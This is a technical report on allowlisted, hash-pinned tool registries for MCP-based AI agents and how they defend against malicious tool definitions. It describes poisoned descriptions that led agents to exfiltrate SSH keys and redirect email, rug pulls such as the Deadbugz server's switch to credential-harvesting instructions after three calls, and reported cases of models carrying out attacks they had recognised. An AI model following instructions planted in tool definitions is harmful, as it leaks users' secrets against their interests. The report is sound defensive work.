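# Allowlisted and Hash-Pinned Tool Registries for AI Agents

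## How agents learn about tools, and what can change after approval

An allowlisted, hash-pinned tool registry is a security control for AI agents. It lists reviewed tools and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each tool's definition at the time of review. An agent may use only the listed tools, and only while the definitions it receives match the stored hashes. The control exists because most agents get their tool definitions from outside servers while they run, and a server's operator can change those definitions at any time.

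Here, an agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the result and repeats until the task looks done. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software has to run the calls it writes, for example to open a file or send an email. The model's information about which tools exist and how to use them comes from tool definitions, each of which contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema (a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts).

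Most of the agents discussed here receive tool definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It may run on the user's computer or anywhere on the internet, and its owner may be the user's employer, a large software firm or a stranger. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, explains that the host contains a client for each server it connects to. MCP is very widely used. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its July revision, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

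### One exchange, from listing to call

A client finds out what a server offers by sending a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with definitions in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. One entry from an imaginary bookkeeping server might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice by its number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
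    "properties": {
      "number": { "type": "string", "description": "For example 2026-0417" }
    },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, a schema for results, and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves.

The host then copies the definitions into the model's context, the text it reads before answering, which also contains the operator's instructions and the user's request. Suppose the user asks what a customer owes on invoice 2026-0417. The model selects `find_invoice` as the matching tool and writes a call. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument `2026-0417`. The server runs its own code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context. The model then either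 answers or makes another call.

The weak point is the tool's description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that it is free text with no limit on length or content. The descriptions nested inside the input schema are just as unrestricted. The format does not distinguish text that explains a tool from text that gives the model an order.

The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. But a person who approves a call sees the action and perhaps its arguments. The text that led the model to propose the call is in the tool's definition, which the person may never have read.

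### When the list changes

Developers change tool lists for ordinary reasons, such as adding a feature, fixing a misleading description or retiring a parameter. A server that can announce these changes declares the `listChanged` capability, and should notify every subscribed client when its list changes. The notification doesn't describe the change, so the client has to send `tools/list` again to see the new definitions. The host can put these straight into the model's context, as the notification mechanism has no approval step.

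The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the rules on what a server may list. Earlier versions of MCP had sessions, and a server could give different lists on different connections. The Model Context Protocol project's list of changes records the removal of both. A server may still change its list over time, and it may show fewer tools to a caller with fewer permissions. It must not vary the list from one connection to the next, or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. (Lists also now carry a hint about how long a client may keep a copy.)

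This rule helps when the server is honest, because a reviewer and a user with the same permissions should get the same list if they request it at the same moment. A hostile server can ignore the rule. Each client sees only the responses sent to it, so it can't detect that another client received something different, and a hostile server can change a definition without sending the notification.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the danger of changes after approval to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that protection lies in "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, but host-side review puts the whole burden on the person who inspects calls and leaves the changed definition in the model's context.

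### Three kinds of dynamic discovery

Dynamic tool discovery is when an agent adopts, at run time, tools or tool definitions that were not fixed in advance. The term covers three situations, which a registry handles differently.

In the mildest case, a known server changes its list of tools. Somebody chose the server and may have read its definitions, but the same address now sends different text. In this case, the new text can be compared with a stored fingerprint of the old text.

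An agent may also search a catalogue of thousands of tools and load only the definitions that fit its task, so the host does not have to load them all. If reviewers have approved every entry, the search only decides which approved tool the agent uses. The risk is greater with an open index where anyone can publish, because the search can bring in text that nobody has checked.

In the third situation, an agent connects to a server that nobody chose beforehand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) describes systems in which an agent, as it works, queries the capabilities of other agents, which present themselves as MCP servers, and hands them tasks. With WebMCP, a web page can also offer tools to an agent that visits it, and the experiments in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) attacked agents this way. They used a polyfill, a script that supplies a feature the browser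 lacks, so results may differ in a browser with native support. No earlier approval exists in these cases, so a strict registry can only refuse the connection.

### Tool poisoning, rug pulls and impersonation

Tool poisoning means placing instructions in a tool definition that steer the agent against its user's interests. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025. It demonstrated the attack with a tool called `add`, which added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, pass its contents along in an extra parameter called `sidenote`, and cover this with an explanation of arithmetic. An agent in the code editor Cursor followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the key.

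In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server at the same time. The malicious server supplied a tool description with the claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons, and the agent sent the user's mail there using the trusted server's tool. So a poisoned definition can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never calls the tool it belongs to, as long as the definition is in the agent's context.

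A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool that someone has already approved. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) contains the classic demonstration. A server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, with an innocuous one-line description. On its second launch, the server sent a different description under the same name, with instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. Some clients had shown the user the original description but did not notify them that it had changed. Most changes to a definition are innocent. Drift is the neutral term for any difference between what someone approved and what the server sends now.

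The third abuse is impersonation, in which a server or tool passes itself off as one the user trusts. MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity, as Shen and colleagues note, so trust rests on a web address or a path on the user's disk. Under the specification, a tool's name should be unique within one server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and clients should not rely on the name a server gives itself to tell servers apart. A fingerprint does not help if someone approved the impostor.

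### Deadbugz

The running example in this report is a campaign from August 2026, which Fogel (2026) disclosed for the company Pillar Security in *Deadbugz* on 12 August. It centred on an MCP server called `productivity-suite`, which had two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.

The server counted each client's `tools/call` requests. Once the count reached three, it stopped returning ordinary documentation and instead returned instructions to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and Kubernetes configuration (Kubernetes is software for running server clusters), and to hide the search from the user. A reviewer who connected, read the two harmless definitions, tried each tool once and left would have seen nothing wrong. The change needed no software update because the later instructions were in the server's code from the start. An artifact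 digest, which is a hash of the code and not of the definitions, would therefore have stayed the same.

The July revision forbids a tool list from changing because the client has made three calls, but the rule did not prevent this change and could not have.

The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files that its maintainers can accept or reject. One account opened 23 of them in 74 minutes on the evening of 10 August, in unrelated AI and developer-tool projects. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the local machine, and two were submissions to directories. When Fogel reviewed them, projects had closed 19 and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub, which suggests that the campaign largely failed at the first human check, although a maintainer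 could have copied a change over by hand.

The disclosure names no victim, reports no stolen data and does not describe an agent obeying the hidden instructions. Pillar's researchers triggered the change with harmless text requests and read the responses. The screenshots from the live server show the new instructions arriving through `prompts/get`, a separate MCP request that fetches ready-made prompts, while the published source code also returns altered tool descriptions. A client that fingerprinted only its tool definitions would therefore have missed part of the attack. The harm from the altered tool list might also have been limited, because in all the frameworks (software for building agents) that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the client requests the list at most once per session. An agent built on one of these frameworks would not have received the altered definitions until a later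 session, and then only if the server still recognised the client.

Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that someone has built a working rug pull and tried to distribute it, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

### How far definitions steer agents

Tool definitions are meant to influence agents, and a model that ignored them could not use tools. The open question is how often a model will follow a definition against its user.

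*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. The benchmark used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and had 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. Each test placed the poisoned tool's definition in the model's context beside the server's real tools and recorded which call the model chose. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. The highest success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. The score counted calls that models chose to make, whether or not those calls would have caused harm.

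Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions that older benchmarks had hidden in tool results and pasted them into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. Effective descriptions told the model when to act, what to do, and why this was supposedly necessary, while a bare command tended to fail.

Those models are now old. The best source on the current state is Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026. They combined 18 models with 12 configurations (eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's API on its own) and ran each combination through 45 attack scenarios. Every agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A decoy web server stood in for the attacker and logged whatever it received.

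The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid trials, or 22.9%. Some scenarios put the malicious text in a tool's results rather than its definition. Direct poisoning of descriptions, the largest class, succeeded 27.2% of the time.

The trials counted as successful had different outcomes. In 64.9% of them, the evidence was a call that served the attacker. In 23.0%, the decoy server was contacted but did not receive the secret, and in 12.1% it received the secret. Confirmed theft occurred in about 2.8% of all valid trials. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 trials the model called a tool on the malicious server, and those tools only recorded the call and transmitted nothing.

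The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

More capable models are no longer easier to steer as a general rule. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that they often were, because they followed instructions better. Anthropic's newer models resisted steering far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer and larger models did worse than their predecessors. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation for the difference is how much work each provider has put into resistance.

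A firm that uses the most resistant models still has reason to check tool definitions, although the study's results give some support to skipping the checks and are the best argument against having a registry at all. The scenarios came from published techniques, so a model may have been trained on similar attacks, and a new attack could succeed more often. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 also identified the text as an attack and then carried it out anyway. The study is less informative about rug pulls because every test was a single exchange and the results give no separate rate for definitions that change after approval.

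The frameworks provided almost no deliberate protection. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that none of the frameworks inspects descriptions or compares one tool list with the next. The clearest exception was unintentional. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which alone stopped 14 scenarios in which the malicious server had copied a legitimate tool's name.

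### Hashes, signatures and pins

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

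That makes a hash useful as a pin. When a reviewer approves a definition, the registry stores its hash. Each time the definition is received later, the client or a gateway (a proxy between agents and tool servers) can then recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. If the hashes differ, the definition has changed, but the hash cannot show what changed or whether the change is harmful. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in the notice that named tool poisoning, and soon afterwards built it into a scanner, as *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes.

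Unlike a hash pin, a digital signature shows who vouches for a text. The signer computes the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A publisher who turns malicious can sign a poisoned definition, and the signature will be valid, but the definition will not match the old pin.

### The case in six premises

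Defenders of pinned registries argue that an organisation should confine its agents to reviewed tools whose definitions match a stored hash. Their argument depends on six premises.

1. **Definitions influence what agents do.** The July 2026 results support this, very unevenly. For some models a poisoned definition is close to a coin toss, and for the most resistant ones it hardly ever works with known attacks.

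2. **Tools change after review.** Deadbugz and the WhatsApp demonstration show that they can, with bad intent. How often they do, and how much of the drift is harmless, decides whether a mismatch is a useful alarm or a daily nuisance.

3. **Reviewers can recognise a harmful definition.** A pin preserves whatever the reviewer approved, mistakes included. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple automatic scanner that flagged 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed instructions phrased as policy statements or written in another language, and it could not catch scenarios that kept the malicious text out of the description. They did not test human reviewers.

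4. **A client can tell whether it is receiving what was reviewed.** The comparison of hashes is trivial. The hard part is to decide which text goes into the hash, as the Deadbugz instructions that arrived through `prompts/get` make plain, and to write it out in a canonical form, so that two equivalent versions of a definition do not give different hashes.

5. **An unchanged definition means an unchanged tool.** This is the premise most open to doubt. The definition is a text that the server sends, and the code that runs when the agent calls the tool is something else. An operator can replace the code and leave every word of the definition alone.

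6. **The cost in reviews and missing tools is worth bearing.** Somebody has to read each definition, and read it again when it changes. In the meantime agents go without tools that might have helped them, including every tool on a server that nobody thought of in advance.

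## What an allowlist permits: names, publishers, addresses and versions

Premise 4 is that a client can tell whether it is receiving what a reviewer approved. This depends partly on knowing which server sent the text, because a match means little otherwise. How well an allowlist identifies the server depends on what its entries name.

### What an entry can name

Suppose a firm has reviewed the bookkeeping server that offers `find_invoice`. The loosest allowlist entry it can write is a display name, such as "Bookkeeping". Anyone can give a server that name, so the entry admits impostors. It also admits every later version of the real server.

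An entry can instead name a publisher. This is an improvement if publishers have to prove who they are, but the entry also permits tools that the publisher hasn't written yet. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can add tools under the same entry, and so can anyone who buys the company.

A web address is harder to copy because a client connecting over HTTPS checks a certificate showing that the server controls the domain. But the operator can replace everything served at the address, and the domain can pass to a new owner. Careless patterns are also a risk. For example, an entry that permits every subdomain of a hosting company admits all of that company's customers.

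If the server is a package that runs on the user's own machine, the entry can name a version, such as 2.3.1. An ordinary update is then not on the list until someone approves it. Some package indexes may let a publisher replace the files of an existing version, so the same version number can refer to new code. If the entry also includes an artifact digest, the replaced code won't match it, because new code gives a new hash. Even then, the program can fetch new instructions from the internet while it runs.

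Neither a version nor a digest is much use for a remote server, because the client never receives the code. The operator may state a version number, but the client can't check it.

An entry can also name a single tool. The firm might permit `find_invoice` but not `delete_invoice` from the same server, which limits the damage a hostile operator can do and keeps out tools added later. The entry has to name the server as well, or it permits a tool called `find_invoice` from any server. The operator can still rewrite the tool's description and schema, and the tool will stay on the list.

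Permission for a tool usually covers whatever arguments the model supplies. Infosecurity Magazine reported a test by the security company OX Security. It used the coding agent Claude Code with an old model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user approved with an "always-allow" permission. The server then asked for sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and received them without another prompt. Anthropic responded that always-allow is documented to work this way.

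The strictest entry identifies an exact tool definition by its hash. The operator can't change the hashed text, but can still change the code that runs when the agent calls the tool.

These entries can't be ranked on a single scale of strictness, because a digest fixes a tool's code while a definition hash fixes the text of its definition. A firm can use both for a package it runs on its own machines. For a remote server run by someone else, the strictest available entry combines the server's address, the tool's name and the hash of its definition.

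### Why a server's own name proves nothing

A client may hold two names for the same server: the label in the client's configuration file and the name the server reports for itself. The server's operator can choose any reported name, and the label is only as trustworthy as whoever edited the file. An allowlist that matches on either name can admit an unapproved server under an approved name.

Tool names have the same weakness. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often a model sends a request to the wrong provider's tool, a failure they call misbinding. They connected a client to an attacker's server and a legitimate one, which offered a tool named `data_fetch_and_store` that fetched a dataset and stored it. The attacker could change only its own tool, not the legitimate server, the client or the network.

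The researchers varied three parts of the attacker's definition. The name was either identical to the legitimate one or unrelated. The description was unrelated, copied, or a version of the original with added claims such as "enterprise-approved". The schema either accepted the arguments that the task needed or did not. Five models were tested on each of the twelve resulting combinations. Each model received ten phrasings of the same request, five times each, which made 50 trials per model and combination and 3,000 in all.

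The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, for five of the twelve combinations:

| Attacker's definition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, incompatible schema | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
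| Same name, copied description, compatible schema | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Same name, claims of authority, compatible schema | 96% | 26% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated name, claims of authority, compatible schema | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

A copied name alone almost never worked. The schema made the largest difference, as the second and third rows show. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly avoided the attacker by asking the user for clarification, which it did in 94% of trials in the third row. Asking is safer than silently choosing the wrong tool, although the user may not know which tool is genuine either. The three models at 100% always chose the attacker's tool, even though half of the ten phrasings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

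In the third row the two tools look almost the same, so a model that picked at random would choose the attacker's about half the time, not 100% of the time. Something else probably determined the choice, such as the order of the tools in the list or the client's handling of duplicate names, but the paper reports no test that varied the order. The results show that a model can't be relied on to find the right provider, not that models prefer impostors, and they cover only the one task that Anbiaee and colleagues tested.

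The last row matters for client design because refusing to load two tools with the same name, as the Pydantic AI framework does, would not stop an attack that uses a different name. The result also held across five unrelated names, with average success rates of 25% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.

Adding more attacker tools sometimes made a model more likely to choose one. When the attacker's tools had the same name, an unrelated description and a compatible schema, Qwen3.7 Max chose an attacker's tool in 40% of trials with one such tool and in 100% with ten. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 28% to zero.

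All of these attacks require the client to be connected to the attacker's server, which an allowlist of server addresses would have prevented. An allowlist of bare tool names would have admitted both copies of `data_fetch_and_store` and left the model to choose between them. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that clients tie each tool to a verified provider, which an allowlist can do only if its entries pair the tool with its server.

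### Public indexes and reviewed registries

A registry can be either a public index that helps people find servers or an organisation's own record of the servers and tools its reviewers have approved. The second kind can serve as an allowlist.

The official MCP registry is a public index, but it can check that a publisher controls a domain. Brennenstuhl (2026), in *A Read-Only MCP Server with Bunny Edge Script*, describes listing a server there for his blog. He used a DNS proof, in which a publisher places a public key in the domain's public records and logs in with the matching private key. This proof is no evidence that the publisher is honest or that anyone has read the server's tool definitions.

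The registry doesn't hold tool definitions, because its format has no place for them. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. The records contained server descriptions, package names, web addresses and dates, but no tool definitions. An organisation that wants to pin definitions therefore has to connect to each server, review what it receives and compute the hashes itself.

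Other catalogues have generally been no stricter. OX Security, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result, found that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

Kraishan scanned source code for 14,353 of the registry's servers and found no tool poisoning, despite the lack of review. The scanner looked for known patterns and would have missed disguised instructions, but openly malicious descriptions like those in published attacks must be rare there. Popularity is a poor guide for reviewers, because the number of GitHub stars a server's code had showed no correlation with the number of weaknesses the scanner found.

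An approved allowlist and a public index of tools are easily confused, partly because they can share a file format. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to publish their allowlists in the format of the official MCP registry, which keeps them from being tied to one vendor. But a firm that copies the public index into its own file has an allowlist that nobody has reviewed.

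### Names that stay while addresses move

Kraishan's census is also the best measurement so far of how listings change. It compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, a total of 37,160 transitions. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions of the server as a whole, and many presumably just improved the wording.

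More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name while their remote address moved to a different host. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves was malicious and thinks most were routine migrations, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry's records. If an allowlist entry specifies only the registry listing, a client that looks up the address again will connect to the new host without a review. If the entry specifies the address, the new host will be blocked until someone reviews it.

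The stricter entry seems to add only a modest amount of work. The registry had 441 such moves in its first eleven months, about 1.2% of all transitions. Only 35.9% of version records list a remote address, so the share of remote servers that moved must be higher than 4.2%, perhaps one in ten. A firm with 50 remote servers might have had to approve about five moves in that time.

Servers that changed also tended to do so early, with a median of zero days to the first change. Much of this may be authors correcting new listings, but a review from the day of publication is still often out of date.

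Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. This is a correlation, and only 56% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were genuine. A reviewer could still reasonably treat silent changes as a reason to look more closely.

Keeping the old address is also risky, because a client that saved it will go on connecting to it after the operator has moved away. If the operator lets the domain lapse, somebody else can register it. OX Security looked for such cases among 5,095 hostnames from three public registries, including the official one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, over 2% of them, more than a hundred, no longer resolved to a machine. Some were unregistered and open to purchase, though the magazine doesn't report how many.

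A buyer could obtain a valid certificate for such a domain, and the address would still match its allowlist entry. Pinning the tool definitions would help only if the buyer changed the text. Tool definitions are rarely secret, so the buyer could copy the old ones exactly and run new code behind them. A matching pin therefore doesn't prove who is running the server.

### Where the list takes effect

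A list of approved tools has no effect unless software blocks the others. AWS warns against keeping the registry as a static document, which agents can bypass. Its guidance describes controls at the client, a gateway and the network.

For developers' tools, the client enforces the allowlist. An organisation puts the list on a web server, and each client fetches it at startup and then typically every 24 hours. The client blocks any server that isn't listed, including one installed on the developer's own machine. This works only if the client supports the setting and has been configured to use it, so a developer who opens a different program may face no restriction. Administrators can also override the organisation's setting for particular accounts. AWS gives the example of a firm that disables MCP by default and permits it for certain teams. A careless exception could permit much more than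 the main rule.

AWS supports version pinning in the same file. When an administrator changes the version number, clients restart with the new version. This keeps everyone on the reviewed version, but a mistaken edit can also reach every developer within about a day.

A gateway can apply the same rules to all agents that connect through it. AWS states that its AgentCore Gateway does not deny access by default. Once an administrator adds a service, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that service's tools. To restrict access, the administrator has to add custom access code or rules in Cedar, a policy language, that refuse whatever they don't expressly permit. Adding only reviewed tools keeps out unreviewed ones, but without further restrictions every agent that can reach the gateway can use the whole list. The gateway also has no control over an agent that can still connect to servers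 directly.

Network rules can block that direct route. AWS recommends private connections and firewall rules so that agents reach only the servers they need. But a firewall filters by address and usually can't distinguish between tools inside an encrypted connection. It also can't control a server on the developer's own machine until that server tries to connect elsewhere. The most common mistake is to allow all outgoing web traffic, which makes the firewall useless for this purpose.

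None of these controls necessarily checks a tool's definition. AWS recommends recording each tool's name, approved version, permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. These fields don't include a hash of the definition, so the record alone can't be used to detect that a remote server has changed the definition's text.

An earlier paper, *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025), adds a check at the tool itself. It proposes a registry to counter "tool squatting", which means deceptively registering or representing a tool. The registry follows the "zero trust" principle, under which the system verifies every request and trusts no component in advance. Only an administrator can register a tool or an agent.

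Before using a tool, an agent proves its identity to the registry. The registry checks whether the tool is on that agent's list and whether a policy permits the request. The policy can, for example, restrict use to certain times of day or require a minimum trust score, which depends on how current the tool's software is and whether its components have known vulnerabilities. If the request passes, the agent receives a short-lived credential that works only for that tool and presents it to the tool.

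This last step makes the registry hard to bypass for tools the organisation runs, because those tools can reject any call without a fresh credential. It does little against a hostile outside server, which will accept calls from anyone.

The design also depends heavily on the administrator. Narajala and colleagues assume a trusted one, yet in one of their two worked examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner and gives it access to every code repository. They mention two-person review as an option, and this example is a good reason to require it. The architecture is sensible, but they did not test how many attacks it would stop, and they left the formula for the trust score to future work.

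### Deadbugz against each kind of entry

An allowlist would have protected best against Deadbugz before anyone approved the server. If a maintainer had merged one of the pull requests that added `productivity-suite` to a project's configuration, a client with a strict allowlist would still have refused to connect, because the server wasn't on the list. But the allowlist must be kept where the pull request can't change it. If it is in the same repository as the configuration, the attacker can propose changes to both files at once. An attacker can also get past a list that matches on display names by giving the server an approved name.

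The case is harder if a reviewer tried the two harmless tools and approved them. The table shows the effect each kind of allowlist entry would have had after the third call, when the server began sending malicious instructions.

| What the entry names | Would the server still match after the third call? |
|---|---|
| Display name | Yes, the name is the same. |
| Publisher | Yes, the same publisher runs it. |
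| Web address | Yes, the new instructions come from the approved address. |
| Package version | The client has no package to check for the remote server. A packaged copy would keep its version number. |
| Artifact digest | The client can't compute one for the remote server. A packaged copy would still match, because its code never changed. |
| Single tool | Yes, an altered description under an approved tool name still matches. |
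| Exact definition | No, if the client fetches the tool list again and receives an altered description. Instructions that arrive through `prompts/get` would escape the check. |

A client could close that last route by accepting only prompts that a reviewer has approved, whichever server they come from. The rule that keeps out unlisted tools would then cover everything a server can place in the model's context.

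## What to hash in a tool definition

An allowlist entry can identify the server that sent a definition. The other half of premise 4 concerns the definition's text, and depends on which fields the client hashes and how it serializes them first. If the hash covers too little, harmful changes get through. If meaningless differences change the hash, reviewers get false alarms and learn to approve changes without reading them.

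### The procedure

1. **Receive the raw definitions.** The client or gateway sends `tools/list` and keeps the answer exactly as it arrived. A server may spread a long list over several pages, so the client has to fetch them all. The answer also contains a page marker and a caching time, which belong to no tool and can change on their own, so the client separates the tools and hashes each one individually.
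2. **Choose the fields.** The safest default is the whole definition.
3. **Write them in canonical form**, so that two equivalent versions give the same bytes.
4. **Compute the SHA-256 hash** of those bytes.
5. **Store the hash** under the tool's name and an identity for the server that comes from the host's own configuration, such as the server's web address or the command that starts it. The registry should also keep the full text, because nobody can work out from two hashes what changed.
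6. **Compare on every later listing**, before any of the text reaches the model.
7. **Refuse on a mismatch.** The client hides the tool from the model, blocks calls to it and shows a reviewer the old and new text. It also refuses a tool that has no pin.

A reviewer approves the definition before step 5, but some software skips this review. The security company Trail of Bits offers a wrapper for MCP servers that uses "trust on first use", which generally means accepting whatever the server sends first and checking later versions against it. This is convenient for one developer on one machine, but a tool that was poisoned from the start gets a valid pin.

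### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer has approved this shortened version of the invoice tool:

```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice by its number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

The canonical form puts the keys in alphabetical order at every level and removes the spaces and line breaks between them:

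```json
{"description":"Look up an invoice by its number","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoice"}
```

A month later the server's developer updates a library, and the server now sends the same keys in a different order:

```json
{"inputSchema":{"required":["number"],"type":"object","properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}}},"name":"find_invoice","description":"Look up an invoice by its number"}
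```

If only the order of the fields in a tool definition changes, a hash of the raw text would differ from the stored one. Sorting the fields before hashing makes the text identical to the approved version, so the hash matches and nobody has to review the change.

Then the developer adds a parameter. The canonical form becomes:

```json
{"description":"Look up an invoice by its number","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"},"send_copy_to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoice"}
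```

Adding a parameter changes the hash, so the client refuses the tool. The new parameter may be something customers asked for or a way to get invoices out of the company. A pin on the description alone would still match, because the description hasn't changed.

### Rules for the canonical form

*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form for JSON that suits hashing tool definitions. It sorts keys at every level, removes whitespace between elements, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result in UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes.

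The scheme preserves the order of lists because that order can carry meaning in JSON. In a tool definition, though, the order sometimes makes no difference. A schema that requires `number` and `year` accepts the same calls as one that requires `year` and `number`, but the two have different hashes, so reordering the fields causes a false alarm. Avoiding this requires software that can interpret schemas as well as parse JSON.

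The scheme also forbids duplicate keys in an object. They are a security risk because programs differ in which copy they keep. If a definition had two descriptions, the program computing the hash might read one and the host the other.

Every program that computes or checks a pin has to follow the same rules for serializing JSON. By default, Python's standard JSON function adds spaces after commas and colons, while JavaScript's adds none. A registry written in Python and a client written in JavaScript could both sort the keys correctly and still compute different hashes for the same tool definition.

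### Which fields existing tools hash

The model needs the name, description and input schema in a tool definition, while people see the title and icon. The host may use the annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data, to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. Since the July revision, the input schema can also contain a marker that makes the client copy an argument into a network header, where machines along the route can read it.

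Existing pinning tools differ widely in what they hash. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined the scanner that Invariant Labs built after coining the term "tool poisoning". It hashed only the tool's description, using MD5, an older hash function for which attackers can construct two texts with the same hash. When the paper's test server added a parameter but left the description unchanged, the scanner gave no warning. Version 0.4.6 removed pinning.

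ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection*, the manual for a library that checks tool calls, describes nearly the reverse. Its hash covers the tool's name and schema but leaves out the main description, the place where most published attacks put their instructions. The command-line tool mcpseal hashes the name, description and input schema. An optional check in the AI SDK, a kit for building agents from the web company Vercel, covers the description, input schema and title, according to the source code on Socket, a site that inspects software packages.

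| Tool | What the hash covers | A change it would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' scanner, until its makers removed pinning | Description | A new parameter |
| ai-tool-guard | Name and input schema | A rewritten description |
| mcpseal | Name, description and input schema | A new title or changed annotations |
| Vercel's AI SDK, if a developer turns the check on | Description, input schema and title | Changed annotations |

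Most hosts have no such check. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products, including Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and the protocol's own software kits. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of the six asks for a new approval when a tool's schema starts to accept more. VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to an identifier that it derives from the tool's name, so the approval survives the change. (They ran four of the products, read the code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the rest.)

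*Tool Fingerprinting*, part of the manual for the MCP server framework FastMCP, defines no standard hash because different applications depend on different fields. That is reasonable for a developer checking whether an update will break an application, but a security pin has to work against an attacker who looks for a field the hash leaves out.

Pinning only a tool's input schema reduces the number of reviews, but it is a poor way to save effort because tool poisoning usually happens in descriptions. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. Pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, against 1,197 for pinning only the input schemas. The other 807 approvals were for changes to only a description or title.

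### Twenty hashing policies compared

The most detailed test of these choices is *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by the pseudonymous jkelly-dev1. jkelly-dev1 combined four choices of fields with five ways of preparing the text to make 20 hashing policies, then wrote eight harmful changes that a policy should catch and three harmless ones that it should ignore.

The harmless changes were a new key order, different spacing in a description, and a schema rewritten with internal references. An internal reference lets a schema define something once and point to it from elsewhere in the same tool definition. Resolving the reference replaces the pointer with what it points to.

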